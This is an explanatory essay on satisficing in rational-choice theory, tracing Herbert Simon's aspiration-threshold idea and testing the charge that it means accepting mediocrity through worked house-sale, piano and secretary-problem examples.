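# Does satisficing mean accepting mediocrity? How the aspiration threshold determines the outcome

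## What does it mean to satisfice?

To satisfice is to search through options and take the first that meets a set threshold. Someone who signs for the first flat they find below a certain rent and within half an hour of work is satisficing. Someone who visits and ranks every flat on the market before signing is optimising, which means choosing the best option on a stated measure. Psychologists and philosophers often call this "maximising". Both ideas belong to the theory of rational choice, which deals with how people choose and how they ought to. Critics complain that a satisficer settles for mediocre results. Defenders answer that the rule does not specify how high the threshold must be, so someone who sets a high threshold may end up with something very good.

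"Satisficing" is a Northumbrian word for "satisfying", as Gigerenzer and Brighton note in *Homo Heuristicus* (2009). Herbert Simon, an American social scientist who won the 1978 Nobel prize in economics, brought it into the study of decisions. He worked out the procedure in an economics journal in 1955 without naming it. He named it a year later in a paper for psychologists, according to *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022), a survey of more than sixty years of research.

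### The chooser who knows everything

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon (1955) criticized the "economic man" of traditional economic theory. According to Simon's Nobel lecture (1978), the theory requires this chooser to know every option open to him and to know, or be able to compute, the consequences of each. He must also be certain how he values those consequences now and how he will value them later. Finally, he must be able to compare them all, however different, on one consistent scale of utility, so that he only has to calculate which option is best.

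The 1955 paper gives three standard rules for calculating which option to choose. If each option leads to one certain outcome, the chooser takes the option with the highest pay-off. If an option may lead to several outcomes and he knows their probabilities, he weights each pay-off by its probability, adds up the results for each option, and takes the option with the highest total, or expected value. If he doesn't know the probabilities, he can take the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Under each rule, he has to evaluate all the options, or at least all those he is considering, before he can pick one.

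Simon objected that there was "a complete lack of evidence" that people perform such computations, or could, in complex choices. He used chess to show the difficulty. The rules are simple and nothing on the board is hidden, but he estimated that sixteen moves in the middle game, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. In the two positions he tried, a player who looked for a move leading to a clearly won position, without asking whether it was the best, had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play.

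Simon's doubts went back to a field study of public playgrounds in Milwaukee in 1934–35, which he described in his Nobel lecture. Two agencies jointly ran the playgrounds and quarrelled over how to split the money between maintenance and play supervision. According to his economics books, the managers should have split it so that the last dollar spent on each activity brought the same return. They couldn't, because nobody could measure those returns. The public works administrator thought of a playground as a patch of green in a crowded city, while the recreation administrator thought of it as a place where children play with adult help.

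Simon wanted to replace economic man with a chooser who has the information and computing power that people actually have. He thought his definitions of rational choice might be useful as advice as well as description, so the question of whether satisficing is a *good* way to choose was there from the start. According to Artinger and colleagues, his 1956 paper, "Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment", showed how an organism with very limited mental powers can survive by satisficing, provided its strategy suits its environment. The phrase "bounded rationality", now attached to all this work, first appeared in 1957, according to Competition Policy International, which reprinted the 1955 paper.

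### Selling a house in three steps

Simon explained the procedure with a person selling a house. Offers arrive one at a time, and the seller has to accept or refuse each one before the next comes. The seller regards $15,000 (a 1955 figure) as an acceptable price, so he sorts offers into satisfactory and unsatisfactory and ignores finer differences. The boundary is his aspiration threshold, the lowest quality he will accept. Simon, like much of the literature, called it the "aspiration level".

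Artinger and colleagues condense the procedure into three steps:

1. Set a threshold.
2. Examine options until one meets or exceeds the threshold, and take it.
3. If no option has met the threshold within a fixed period, change it by a particular amount and return to step 2.

Simon did not number the steps, and he was vaguer about the last one. Without calculating any probabilities, his seller starts with quite a high price, watches the offers come in, and gradually adjusts the price down or up until he gets an offer he accepts.

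Suppose the seller sets his threshold at $17,000 and plans to keep it there for three days. The offers on those days are $14,200, $15,500 and $14,800, and he turns them all down. On the fourth morning he lowers the threshold to $16,000, and that day he gets an offer of $16,400 and sells. A buyer would have offered $17,300 on the sixth day, but the seller never finds that out.

Simon himself raised the obvious objection that $16,000 and $25,000 are both satisfactory prices, yet any sensible person would rather have $25,000. He replied that the seller may have to decide on one offer before seeing the other. Sorting offers into satisfactory and unsatisfactory may also be a fair approximation when extra money adds little once the seller has enough. If several acceptable offers arrive on the same day, Simon's seller takes the highest.

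The idea of a moving threshold came from psychology. Artinger and colleagues trace the term "level of aspiration" to Tamara Dembo, who used the German *Anspruchsniveau* in 1931, and to Kurt Lewin, who used the English phrase in 1935. Dembo was Lewin's student in Berlin. Her 1931 work was a study of anger in which she gave people tasks that had no solution, according to *Lewin und Heider*, a German account of Lewin's friendship with the psychologist Fritz Heider. She returned to the level of aspiration in 1944 with Lewin, Pauline Sears and Leon Festinger, in work that *Tamara Dembo*, an online biography from Feminist Voices, ranks among her most important.

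Simon took from this research the finding that aspirations rise where good options are plentiful and fall where they are scarce. Such threshold adaptation, raising or lowering the threshold in light of what the search turns up, can also keep the chooser from searching forever. The first two steps don't ensure that any option will pass. A threshold that no available option meets is unattainable, and a seller who clings to one never sells his house. If repeated failure lowers the threshold, something will eventually pass. Simon noted that the chooser can instead keep the threshold and look at options he had not considered before, as a seller might by advertising in the next city. Simon thought that more persistent choosers widen the search more and lower the threshold less. It is harder to say how to adjust a threshold *well*, and his 1955 paper offers only rough suggestions.

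### What the threshold settles

The rule has two parts, a search and a threshold. The search supplies options in some order. It can involve gathering information from outside, as when the seller waits for buyers, or thinking through consequences, as when a chess player pictures her opponent's replies. The threshold determines which option ends the search.

The threshold therefore determines both how good the chosen option must be and how long the search lasts. In the same series of invented offers, one of $15,100 arrives on the fifth day, and the seller never changes his threshold.

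| Threshold | Day of sale | Sale price |
|---|---|---|
| $14,000 | 1 | $14,200 |
| $15,000 | 2 | $15,500 |
| $16,000 | 4 | $16,400 |
| $17,000 | 6 | $17,300 |
| $18,000 | no sale in six days | none |

Every seller in the table satisfices. The order of the offers matters too. If the $17,300 offer had come on the first day, any seller with a threshold of $17,000 or less would have taken it.

Examining one more option usually takes money, time or effort, which is called the search cost. For the seller, it includes another day of upkeep. The net result is the value of the option taken minus the total search cost. If each day costs $200, the seller who sold on the fourth day for $16,400 has spent $800 on the search, so his net result is $15,600.

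Economists have treated this problem as one of optimisation. In 1961 George Stigler described a buyer of a second-hand car who keeps looking until the cost of further search equals its return. Simon had already made a similar calculation in the appendix to his 1955 paper (in his Nobel lecture he places it in the 1956 paper). If the seller knows how likely each offer is on every future day, he can compute the best price to hold out for each morning. But Simon doubted that sellers have such almost complete information about future offers, and he thought that people generally don't know their search costs either.

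In *Striking a Blow for Sanity in Theories of Rationality*, Gigerenzer (2004) argued against Stigler that a buyer who calculates the ideal moment to stop searching needs a new kind of omniscience, because he must foresee the benefits and costs of searching further. A satisficer with a threshold can act without those estimates, but he still needs a way to set the threshold.

### Risk and uncertainty

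Artinger and colleagues sort the research on satisficing by how much the chooser knows in advance. Under risk, the chooser knows all the options, all their possible outcomes and the probability of each outcome. A roulette player is in this position, and so is the seller in Simon's appendix. Under uncertainty, nobody can list the options, outcomes and probabilities in advance. Artinger and colleagues use the example of a picnic, which they take from Leonard Savage, the statistician who based expected utility theory on a set of axioms. Things may happen at a picnic that the person planning it could not have known about. A seller who has no idea that the town's largest employer is about to close also faces uncertainty.

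Two further cases fall between these. Sometimes the chooser can list every possible outcome but doesn't know the probabilities, which Artinger and colleagues call ambiguity. Many economists use "ambiguity" and "uncertainty" interchangeably, so the same word can mean different things in different papers. Other problems, such as chess, are well defined and involve no unknown events, but are too large for any person or computer to solve.

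### Several thresholds at once

So far the seller has cared about one thing, the price. A person buying a house cares about price, size, location and the number of rooms, and she can set a threshold for each. In Simon's notation, an option has the values V₁, V₂ and so on for its several attributes, the thresholds are k₁, k₂ and so on, and the option is satisfactory only if Vᵢ ≥ kᵢ for every attribute i. (For price the threshold is a ceiling, so the inequality runs the other way.)

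The alternative is to combine everything into one overall score, but then the buyer needs weights that tell her, for example, how many square metres of floor make up for ten more minutes on the train. Simon doubted that people have such weights. Someone comparing two jobs may care about salary, climate, prestige and how pleasant the work is, and these values may have no common denominator. The classical theory requires one, because an optimiser must be able to rank any two options. On Artinger and colleagues' reading, this is why Simon considered separate thresholds more realistic than a single threshold on overall value.

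A buyer who sets a separate threshold for each feature may choose a different house from one who gives each house an overall score. Suppose the first buyer wants at least 90 square metres and a journey to work of at most thirty minutes. She rejects a house of 200 square metres that is thirty-five minutes away, however cheap and attractive it is. On an overall score, the extra space might outweigh the extra five minutes. If no house meets all her thresholds, she can relax one and keep the others, for example by accepting 80 square metres but not a longer journey.

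Simon applied the same scheme to groups. Each member has their own threshold, and a plan is satisfactory if it meets every threshold. The group can then choose a plan without weighing one member's satisfaction against another's.

### "Good enough" and "best so far"

Simon used the word loosely. In a letter that Gigerenzer printed, he wrote that he had never thought of satisficing as a precisely defined technical term, but had meant it as a signal to economists to pay attention to reality. In his Nobel lecture, he counted even the exact optimum of a simplified model as satisficing, because it is at best a satisfactory answer to the real problem. Some later authors apply the word to any decision method that does not optimise. In the narrower sense, satisficing means searching until an option meets a threshold. This sense makes the charge of mediocrity worth arguing about because it specifies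 when the chooser stops.

Artinger and colleagues report that Simon came to think "best so far" a better summary of his idea than "good enough". They cite the chapter in which Gigerenzer printed Simon's letter, but Simon mentions both phrases side by side there and does not rank them, so the letter is weaker evidence than their report suggests. The two phrases also differ less than they seem to. If a seller keeps his threshold fixed, the first offer to meet it must be the best so far, because every earlier offer fell short. An offer can be good enough without being the best so far only if he lowers the threshold. For example, a seller might refuse $15,500 on Tuesday, drop his threshold to $15,000 on Thursday and take $15,100 on Friday, which is good enough but less than the offer he refused.

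## What exactly does the charge of mediocrity claim?

A seller who refuses $15,500 on Tuesday and takes $15,100 on Friday would strike many people as having settled for something mediocre. They might mean that he aimed too low, or that he didn't much care how the sale turned out. The word covers at least five separate claims:

1. The threshold is low.
2. The satisficer passes up improvements above the threshold.
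3. Nothing principled determines where the threshold should lie.
4. The threshold sinks to whatever the chooser can easily get.
5. The satisficer's attitude is complacent.

A critic can accept one of these claims and reject the others. A stamp collector who buys only flawless stamps has a high threshold, but she still passes up an improvement if she takes the first flawless stamp she sees and ignores a rarer one in the next tray. Few people would call a man complacent for lowering his threshold after eight exhausting months of looking for work.

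### Mediocre compared with what?

A result is mediocre only by comparison with something. The critic may be comparing it with the typical option, the best option in existence, or the best net result the chooser could have had.

Suppose a choir wants a second-hand piano. Fifty are for sale, all at the same price, and a tuner charges £100 per inspection. A typical piano is worth £2,000 to the choir and the best is worth £6,000, though nobody in the choir knows this. The choir will buy the first piano it finds that is worth at least £2,800. The first one inspected is worth £1,900 and the second £3,000, so the choir buys the second, having spent £200 on inspections.

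| Yardstick | Value on that yardstick | What the choir got |
|---|---|---|
| Typical option | £2,000 | £3,000 |
| Best option in existence | £6,000 | £3,000 |
| Best net result | £2,800 | £2,800 |

The choir's piano is 50% better than the typical one but only half as good as the best. The last row depends on the order of inspection. If the £6,000 piano was forty-first in line, the choir would have paid £4,100 to reach it, for a net result of £1,900. In that case the choir did as well as it could, provided no other piano would have left it with more than £2,800. But if the £6,000 piano was fifth in line, the choir could have had a net result of £5,500, and its choice looks poor by that measure too, although it did the same thing with the same information.

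The choir can't know the order in advance, so it is fairer to ask what it could have expected from searching further. In *Rationality Within Reason* (1992), the philosopher David Schmidtz puts the reasoning of Stigler's car buyer into a formula. His "subtle optimizer" multiplies the probability of finding a better option by the gain from finding it, subtracts the cost of further search, and stops when the result is below zero. If the choir sees a one-in-ten chance that the next piano will be better, by £800 on average, one more inspection has an expected gain of £80 and costs £100, so the subtle optimizer also stops at the second piano. Schmidtz points out that she and the satisficer stop for different reasons, but anyone who calls the choir's piano mediocre because a better one existed somewhere must say the same of hers.

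"Good enough" is ambiguous in a similar way. In *Satisficing and Substantive Values*, Hurka separates an absolute threshold, which is a fixed level of goodness, from a comparative one, which requires something reasonably close to the best the chooser could bring about. The choir's £2,800 threshold is absolute. A comparative threshold of 80% of the best available would have been £4,800, ruling out the second piano, but the choir could not have calculated it without knowing about the £6,000 piano.

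### What the rule guarantees

Call the threshold A. A satisficer who completes the search without changing A gets an option worth at least A. The rule guarantees no more than that, because which of these options he gets depends on the order in which they turn up. If the best option is worth U*, his choice falls short of it by at most U* − A. For the choir, this maximum shortfall is £3,200, but with a threshold of £5,500 it would be £500. Raising A therefore strengthens the guarantee.

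The guarantee lapses if the threshold is unattainable, because S is then empty. It covers the option's value before search costs are deducted, so a choir that needs forty inspections to find a piano worth £5,500 nets only £1,500. If the chooser lowers the threshold during the search, the guarantee holds only for the final threshold.

A successful optimiser gets the best available option, but that option may still be bad. Odhnoff (1965), in *On the techniques of optimizing and satisficing*, called it a triviality that an optimal result can be unsatisfactory in a satisficing model. If all fifty pianos have cracked soundboards, an optimiser takes the one with the smallest crack, while a satisficer who insists on a sound instrument buys none. The optimiser could avoid buying a cracked piano by counting "buy nothing" as an option, but then she has to decide how good a piano must be to beat having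 none, and that minimum works much like a threshold. Odhnoff regretted that people treat the difference between optimising and satisficing as a difference in the quality of a choice, and thought it best to avoid using the two words in a general way.

### Who presses each claim, and what would answer it

**The threshold is low.** In *The Paradox of Choice*, the psychologist Barry Schwartz writes that to people who want only the best, satisficers seem willing to "settle for mediocrity". He disagrees, arguing that a satisficer may be just as discriminating and differs only in being content with the "merely excellent". Checking the claim in a particular case requires stating the threshold and comparing it with the available options.

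Hurka raises a harder version of the charge, about the duty to develop one's talents. Bach or Einstein could reach an ordinary threshold of achievement with little effort, and it seems wrong that his duty should end there. But most people could never reach a threshold high enough to stretch Bach, so it would never limit their duty. A defender of satisficing could set each person's threshold by their abilities. Hurka grants that such a comparative threshold would still leave Bach with some duty to develop his talents, but he finds a duty to develop them as far as possible more attractive.

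**The satisficer passes up improvements.** Many economists have made this complaint. Artinger and colleagues write that the appeal of utility maximisation as a norm led many to dismiss satisficing as "an undesirable quirk of human behavior". They also say that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, unlike Simon, assumed that the conditions of the classical theory hold and treated departures from it as lapses of rationality. Moral philosophers make a similar complaint about satisficing consequentialism, the theory that an act is permissible if its results are good enough. Slater writes in *Satisficing consequentialism still doesn't satisfy* that the theory is unpopular because it "permits gratuitous sub-optimal behaviour".

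Tenenbaum, in *Acting and satisficing*, thinks that a house seller may reasonably accept $150,000 even if he expects to get more by waiting. But if a buyer writes down two offers that differ only in price, $150,000 and $160,000, taking the lower one is irrational. A higher threshold doesn't remove the problem, because two offers of different sizes can both exceed it. A defender of satisficing has to show that the better option required some sacrifice or that the chooser didn't know about it. Tucker reports a consensus that someone who doesn't know all her options can appropriately take the best one she knows of, provided it is good enough. Philosophers still dispute whether anyone may decline a better option that they know about and could take without sacrifice.

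**Nothing principled sets the threshold.** The philosopher Henry Richardson argues along these lines in *Satisficing: Not Good Enough* (2004). He agrees with Simon that people can seldom optimise, since they constantly have to trade off values that have no common measure, but he objects to philosophers who turn this insight into a decision strategy. Such a strategy needs a metric of "good enough" that respects those trade-offs and keeps satisficing distinct from optimising. Richardson thinks this pushes its defenders into defining "good enough" by a highly idealised account of what a person prefers. Couto (2006), reviewing the collection that contains the chapter, reports that Richardson sees the same fault in both approaches, because maximising converts everything into utility and satisficing into preference satisfaction.

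The house buyer with separate thresholds for floor area and travel time has this problem. If she would have been delighted with the large house she rejected for being five minutes too far from work, her thresholds don't match what is good enough for her. She could correct them by listing every combination of size and distance she would accept, but anyone able to do that already has the detailed preferences that Simon doubted people have.

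*We Are Optimizers*, a philosophical manuscript, raises a similar objection without relying on incommensurable values. Moe has five offers for his house, each 20% higher than the last and all open at once, and he cares only about price. He calls the fourth offer good enough. If he prefers it to the third because it is higher, the same reason favours the fifth over the fourth, so price can't explain why he draws the line where he does. On this view, satisficing needs a separate justification. Turri, who defends satisficing consequentialism against the philosopher Tim Mulgan in *You Can't Get Away With Murder That Easily*, concedes that its proponents should say more about when an outcome is good enough, and he offers a necessary condition but no sufficient one. A full answer would need a reason for the threshold that doesn't come from the ranking of the options.

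**The threshold sinks.** Simon's account allows for this, since he let repeated failure lower the threshold. The social theorist Jon Elster made a related criticism of utilitarianism in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. He argued that if people stop wanting what they can't have, the satisfaction of their wants is a poor guide to how well they are doing. Meeting a threshold is an equally poor guide if a satisficer meets it only because he has lowered it. The claim is weaker if the threshold has a floor, or if it falls only when good options really are scarce. A seller who lowers his price after advertising widely has learned much more about the market than one who has asked only his neighbours.

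**The attitude is complacent.** Hurka quotes the Victorian philosopher F. H. Bradley, who held that morality requires a person always to try to do the best, and "nothing short of this". Hurka thinks contentment suits pleasure but not achievement. Michael Slote, one of the main philosophical defenders of satisficing, has presented it as an expression of the virtue of moderation. Couto reports Michael Byron's reply that satisficing need not be moderate. A satisficing shopper may have criteria for toothpaste so demanding that she has to try another shop to meet them.

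Evidence about people's motives would help to settle this claim, but the way researchers measure motives can easily presuppose the answer. Schwartz and his colleagues wrote a thirteen-item survey to distinguish maximisers from satisficers. Agreeing with one item, "No matter what I do, I have the highest standards for myself", raises a person's maximising score. When Schwartz rejects the charge of mediocrity, he describes satisficers with very high standards, but those standards would make them score as more maximising on this survey.

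### The defenders' reply

Since the rule leaves A open, defenders can blame a weak guarantee on the threshold and correct the threshold without giving up the rule. The threshold can also rest on something other than taste. A profession or a court may impose a standard of care, the level of skill and diligence it requires of a practitioner in given circumstances. Limits on money or time can also give a reason to stop at one level rather than another. A satisficer whose threshold comes from a demanding standard may reject nearly everything she examines and search for longer than an optimiser who takes into account the time, effort and money that searching requires.

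Some defenders go further and deny that satisficing is a second-best method for people who can't calculate. *What Makes a Good Decision?* (2010) defends "robust satisficing", which means choosing the option that is good enough across the widest range of circumstances. The paper presents this as a different standard of good choice under radical uncertainty.

The reply refutes the claim that satisficers must have low thresholds. It also answers the claim that nothing principled sets the threshold, provided the outside standard is defensible. Moe could not justify his threshold by price alone, but a surgeon who rejects an instrument for failing a sterility standard can point to the infections the standard prevents. Richardson's worry about competing values remains, because whoever wrote the standard had to weigh safety against cost, but the surgeon can apply it without working out her own idealised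 preferences.

The claim about passed-up improvements can still be true at any threshold below the best available, since S may then contain something better than the option taken. Setting A equal to U* would close the gap, but the satisficer would then accept only the best, which in effect makes him an optimiser, and he would need to know U* before he starts. A high starting threshold can also sink. A seller who starts at $17,000 has no more protection on Friday than one who started at $15,000, unless something stops him from lowering the figure. As for complacency, A doesn't show a person's motive. Two surgeons may meet the same strict standard, though one never thinks about improving and the other spends her evenings studying how to do better.

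## How does the height of the threshold change the result?

Raising the threshold raises the minimum quality a satisficer will accept, but he then has to examine more options to find one that meets it. If examining each option takes time or money, beyond some point the extra searching outweighs the benefit of a better option. In a simple house sale, a few lines of algebra are enough to find that point.

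### A house sale worked through

A seller expects offers between $200,000 and $300,000, with every price in that range equally likely. Each offer costs him $2,000 in advertising, viewings and upkeep. Offers arrive one at a time, no offer affects the next, and he can keep collecting them for as long as he likes. He sets a threshold, keeps to it, and sells to the first buyer who meets it.

The algebra is easier on a scale where $200,000 is 0 and $300,000 is 1. An offer of $250,000 is then 0.5, and the $2,000 search cost, c, is 0.02 because it is 2% of the range. We call the threshold a.

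1. A share 1 − a of all offers will pass. If the threshold is $280,000, a is 0.8 and one offer in five passes.
2. The seller therefore needs 1/(1 − a) offers on average, which is five in this case, and they cost him c/(1 − a).
3. The offers that pass lie evenly between a and 1, so his average price is (1 + a)/2, which is 0.9, or $290,000.

Subtracting the cost from the price gives the average net result: (1 + a)/2 − c/(1 − a).

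In *Search*, their survey of the economics of search, McMillan and Rothschild (1994) derive a general version of this formula in a different way. A seller who refuses an offer faces the same search again, but has spent c. If V is the value of searching with threshold a, then V = aV + (1 − a)(1 + a)/2 − c, and solving for V gives the same expression.

To find the best threshold, suppose the seller raises his threshold, a, by a tiny amount. His average price rises by half that amount, and his search bill rises by c/(1 − a)² times that amount. He gains as long as the price rises faster than the bill, so he should stop where ½ = c/(1 − a)². That means (1 − a)² = 2c, and the best threshold is 1 − √(2c). With c at 0.02, the square root is 0.2 and the best threshold is 0.8, or $280,000.

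| Threshold | Offers that pass | Average number of offers | Average price | Average net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | all | 1 | $250,000 | $248,000 |
| $250,000 | 1 in 2 | 2 | $275,000 | $271,000 |
| $280,000 | 1 in 5 | 5 | $290,000 | $280,000 |
| $290,000 | 1 in 10 | 10 | $295,000 | $275,000 |
| $295,000 | 1 in 20 | 20 | $297,500 | $257,500 |
| $298,000 | 1 in 50 | 50 | $299,000 | $199,000 |

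The average price rises with the threshold throughout the table, so a critic who looks only at price will always want the seller to hold out for more. The net result, however, rises only until the threshold reaches $280,000. The complaint about low thresholds is fair for the seller who takes the first offer, since he could have had $32,000 more by being choosier. The seller who holds out for $298,000 gets an excellent price, but after paying for fifty offers he nets less than the lowest possible bid.

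Aiming too high is the more expensive mistake here. Thresholds of $260,000 and $290,000 both net $275,000, although one is $20,000 below the best threshold and the other only $10,000 above it. Taking the first offer does exactly as well as holding out for $296,000. (Two thresholds tie whenever the shares of offers they admit multiply to 2c.)

The seller doesn't need to find the exact best threshold, since any threshold from $260,000 to $290,000 nets at least $275,000. Simon thought that seeking a pay-off above a set amount might come close enough to optimising for practical purposes, provided one could set the amount "reasonably". In this example the reasonable range is fairly wide.

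### A reason for the threshold

Nothing in the prices gave Moe, the seller with five open offers, a reason to set his threshold at the fourth. The seller in the worked example has a reason to set his at $280,000, because he pays $2,000 for each further offer. One offer in five would exceed $280,000, by $10,000 on average, so another offer is worth $2,000 to him, exactly what it costs. *Applications. Markov Models*, a textbook-style chapter on stopping problems, gives this condition for any spread of offers that the seller knows. It writes the condition as E(X − V)⁺ = c, where X is the next offer, V is the threshold and c is the search cost. The left side is the average amount by which the next offer will exceed V, counting it as zero when the offer falls short.

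A seller who accepts $285,000 has good reason to stop, as did the choir that stopped at its second piano. One more offer would improve on that price by only $1,125 on average and would cost $2,000. Moe, however, can compare his five offers for free. When the search cost c is zero, the formula puts the best threshold at the top of the range, so in Moe's case the calculation supports the critics.

The best threshold and the average net result are both $280,000 because a seller who refuses an offer can expect to net that much by starting again. He should therefore accept any offer above $280,000 and refuse any below it. Economists call such a figure a reservation price.

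A seller who follows the best rule never wants to return to a refused offer, so it doesn't matter whether the buyer would come back. An offer below $280,000 was worth less than continuing the search when it arrived, and it is still worth less a month later because nothing about the search has changed.

### Stopping when lucky

The seller could instead decide in advance how many offers to collect and then take the highest. Stigler worked with plans of this kind in 1961. The highest of n evenly spread offers averages n/(n + 1) on the 0 to 1 scale, so the plan nets n/(n + 1) − cn. Collecting six offers nets the most, with an average price of about $285,700, a cost of $12,000, and about $273,700 left over.

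A threshold of $280,000 does better on both counts, with an average price of $290,000 and an average search cost of $10,000. The satisficer does better because he stops as soon as he gets a good enough offer. If the first offer is $299,000, he sells at once, while the seller with the fixed plan pays $10,000 for five more offers that will almost certainly be lower. If the first six offers are all below $280,000, which happens about a quarter of the time, the satisficer keeps looking, but the other seller has to accept the best of the six.

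The satisficer's search costs are less predictable, however. Nearly half of sellers with the $280,000 threshold finish within three offers, but about one in nine needs more than ten. Collecting offers in a batch also has advantages that the example leaves out. Someone who must wait two months for each reply would be unwise to apply to one place at a time. McMillan and Rothschild cite extensions of the theory in which the searcher chooses how many options to examine at once.

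### What moves the best threshold

**Search cost.** As searching gets more expensive, the best threshold falls.

| Cost of each offer | Best threshold | Average number of offers | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $290,000 | 10 | $295,000 |
| $2,000 | $280,000 | 5 | $290,000 |
| $8,000 | $260,000 | 2.5 | $280,000 |
| $32,000 | $220,000 | 1.25 | $260,000 |
| $50,000 | $200,000 | 1 | $250,000 |

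Each time the cost of an offer quadruples, the gap between the best threshold and $300,000 doubles. At $50,000 an offer, the seller should take the first one. His price will be mediocre on average, but no other policy would leave him better off. Sandorf, Campbell and Chorus (2022), in *A simple satisficing model*, report a similar pattern from the economist Charles Manski, who studied the effort of working out one's own preferences. People take the first option if the effort is prohibitive, satisfice if it is moderate, and optimise if it is close to zero. Sandorf and colleagues' own statistical model covers the same range, from taking the first option to maximising utility, depending on the height of the threshold.

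Delay also lowers the best threshold. Suppose each offer takes a month to arrive and the seller values money received a month later at 1% less. The best threshold then falls from $280,000 to about $269,200, even though a 1% discount seems small compared with the other costs of selling a house.

**The spread of offers.** If offers vary more but still average $250,000, the best threshold rises. For evenly distributed offers, it is √(2cw) below the highest possible offer, where w is the width of the range and c is now in dollars. With offers between $237,500 and $262,500, the best threshold is $252,500. With offers between $137,500 and $362,500, it is $332,500, which is also what the seller nets on average. He gains from the wider spread because he can accept a high offer and reject low ones at a cost of $2,000 each. McMillan and Rothschild prove more generally that a wider spread around the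 same average raises both the best threshold and the value of searching.

**Rare but very good options.** Suppose 99 offers in 100 are as before, but one in 100 comes from a developer who will pay $400,000. The best threshold rises only from $280,000 to about $286,800, because developers are too rare to wait for. But if the developer would pay $600,000, the seller should refuse every ordinary offer. He will need 100 offers on average, which will cost him $200,000 and leave him with $400,000. If he kept the $280,000 threshold, he would net about $295,300.

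An ordinary idea of "good enough" costs the most in this case. A seller who compared his threshold only with typical offers would think $280,000 quite demanding, but he would be giving up more than $100,000. Waiting for a developer, however, is a large risk. About one time in seven, the seller will need more than 200 offers and spend over $400,000, leaving him with less than $200,000. The calculation compares averages, and someone who can't afford a run of bad luck may sensibly choose the lower threshold.

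### Several modest thresholds

A house buyer with a separate threshold for each feature can be very selective without being demanding about any of them. Suppose she cares about five features and requires a house to be above the median on each, so half of all houses pass each test. If the features are independent, (½)⁵ of houses, or 1 in 32, pass all five. With ten features, it would be 1 in 1,024. Even a buyer who only rules out the worst fifth on each of five features rejects about two houses in three.

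The houses that pass are usually well above the median, averaging the 75th percentile on each feature. If all five percentiles count equally towards a total, a house at the 75th percentile on everything beats about 97% of the market. But the rule only guarantees a total barely above average, because a house at the 51st percentile on all five features also passes. The buyer would take that house if it were the first to pass, even if she had already rejected one at the 99th percentile on four features and the 49th on the fifth.

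A buyer who could add up each house's percentiles might instead hold out for a house whose total is in the top 1 in 32. She would examine the same number of houses on average, and the one she bought would average about the 78th percentile per feature instead of the 75th. In this example, a buyer who uses separate thresholds gets a house that is only slightly worse on average, and she doesn't have to weigh one feature against another.

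How a chooser combines the thresholds strongly affects how many options pass. Sandorf and colleagues turn the minimum levels on separate attributes into a single threshold, the total utility of an option that just meets all of them. With the five features weighted equally, half the houses on the market pass this threshold, because a house that is weak on one feature can make up for it on another. Only 1 in 32 would pass if a house had to meet each of the five minimum levels separately.

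Real features are rarely independent. If large houses also tend to have big gardens and quiet streets, more than 1 in 32 will pass. If large houses tend to be far from the station, fewer will pass, and perhaps none. Requirements that each sound reasonable can easily be unattainable together, and someone who has been searching for a year may not realise that the problem is the combination rather than any single requirement.

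### When the seller has a deadline

So far the seller could search forever at a constant cost, but the seller in Simon's 1955 appendix must sell by a certain day. The lowest price he should accept on any day equals the average price he can expect if he waits and sets the best thresholds from then on, so he works out the thresholds backwards from the last day.

Suppose the seller will get exactly six offers, evenly spread between $200,000 and $300,000 as before, that they cost him nothing, and that a refused buyer doesn't return. He has to take the sixth offer, which averages $250,000, so he should refuse the fifth if it is below $250,000. Half the time the fifth will be higher, averaging $275,000, and half the time he will go on to the sixth and get $250,000 on average. With two offers left he can therefore expect $262,500, which becomes his threshold for the fourth offer. The same reasoning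 gives thresholds of about $277,500, $274,200, $269,500, $262,500 and $250,000 for the first five offers, and he can expect to sell for about $280,000.

A falling threshold does not prove that the chooser has talked himself into accepting less. This seller might refuse $268,000 on the third day and accept $263,000 on the fourth. He would look just like the seller who turned down $15,500 on Tuesday and took $15,100 on Friday, but he planned every reduction before the first offer arrived, and any other schedule would do worse on average.

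The method is older than Simon. Ferguson (1989), in *Who Solved the Secretary Problem?*, traces it to a lottery puzzle that the mathematician Arthur Cayley published in 1875. A bag holds four tickets, worth £1, £2, £3 and £4. A player may draw up to a set number of tickets, without putting any back, and receives only the value of the last one drawn. Cayley worked backwards and found that the player can expect £2.50 with one draw, about £3.17 with up to two, and about £3.54 with up to three. Leo Moser restated the puzzle in 1956 with evenly spread values, which gives the house seller's schedule.

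According to *Optimal Stopping of a Random Sequence with Unknown Distribution*, Moser also found that as the number of offers, n, grows, the average shortfall from the highest possible value approaches 2/n of the range. Someone who could see all n offers before choosing would fall short by only about half as much, so having to decide on the spot lowers the seller's average sale price. If refused buyers wait, the schedule of thresholds changes, but the course notes *1B Optimal Stopping* show that the best policy for a seller with a fixed selling period is still a threshold.

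### The secretary problem

All the sellers described above know how offers are distributed. In the secretary problem, the chooser knows much less. An employer interviews a known number of applicants for one job, in random order. She can rank those she has seen but has no other measure of their quality, and she can't go back to anyone she has rejected. She succeeds only if she hires the best applicant, and hiring the second best is worth no more to her than hiring the worst.

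The best strategy is to reject the first k applicants and then hire the next one who is better than all of them. The best of the first k sets the threshold. To find the right k, suppose there are n applicants and the best one comes in place j, after the first k. The employer hires her only if nobody in between has already passed the threshold. This happens when the best of the first j − 1 applicants was among the first k, which has a probability of k/(j − 1). The best applicant has a 1/n chance of being in any given place, so the total chance of success is (k/n) × [1/k + 1/(k + 1) + … + 1/(n − 1)].

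If there are many applicants and the employer rejects a share x of them at the start, her chance of hiring the best one is close to −x ln x. This chance peaks at about 37% when x = 1/e, which is also about 37%. If she can measure each applicant's quality and knows how quality is distributed, her chance rises to about 58%, as Gilbert and Mosteller showed in 1966. Artinger and colleagues class both strategies as satisficing, even though hiring the single best applicant is a perfectionist goal.

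The 37% rule can also lead to ordinary results. If the best applicant is among the first 37%, nobody later will pass the threshold, and the employer ends up with whoever comes last. This happens more than a third of the time. The problem treats this as no worse than hiring the second best, because only the best applicant has any value, but few real employers feel that way.

Todd and Miller (1999), in *From Pride and Prejudice to Persuasion*, tested other goals in computer simulations of people looking for a partner. Rules with a much shorter initial sample did better than the 37% rule on many of these goals. One such rule, "Try a Dozen", worked well for widely varying numbers of prospects, and its user doesn't need to know how many there will be. *Searching for the next best mate* reports similar simulations, in which simple "Take the Next Best" rules beat the 37% rule on several measures.

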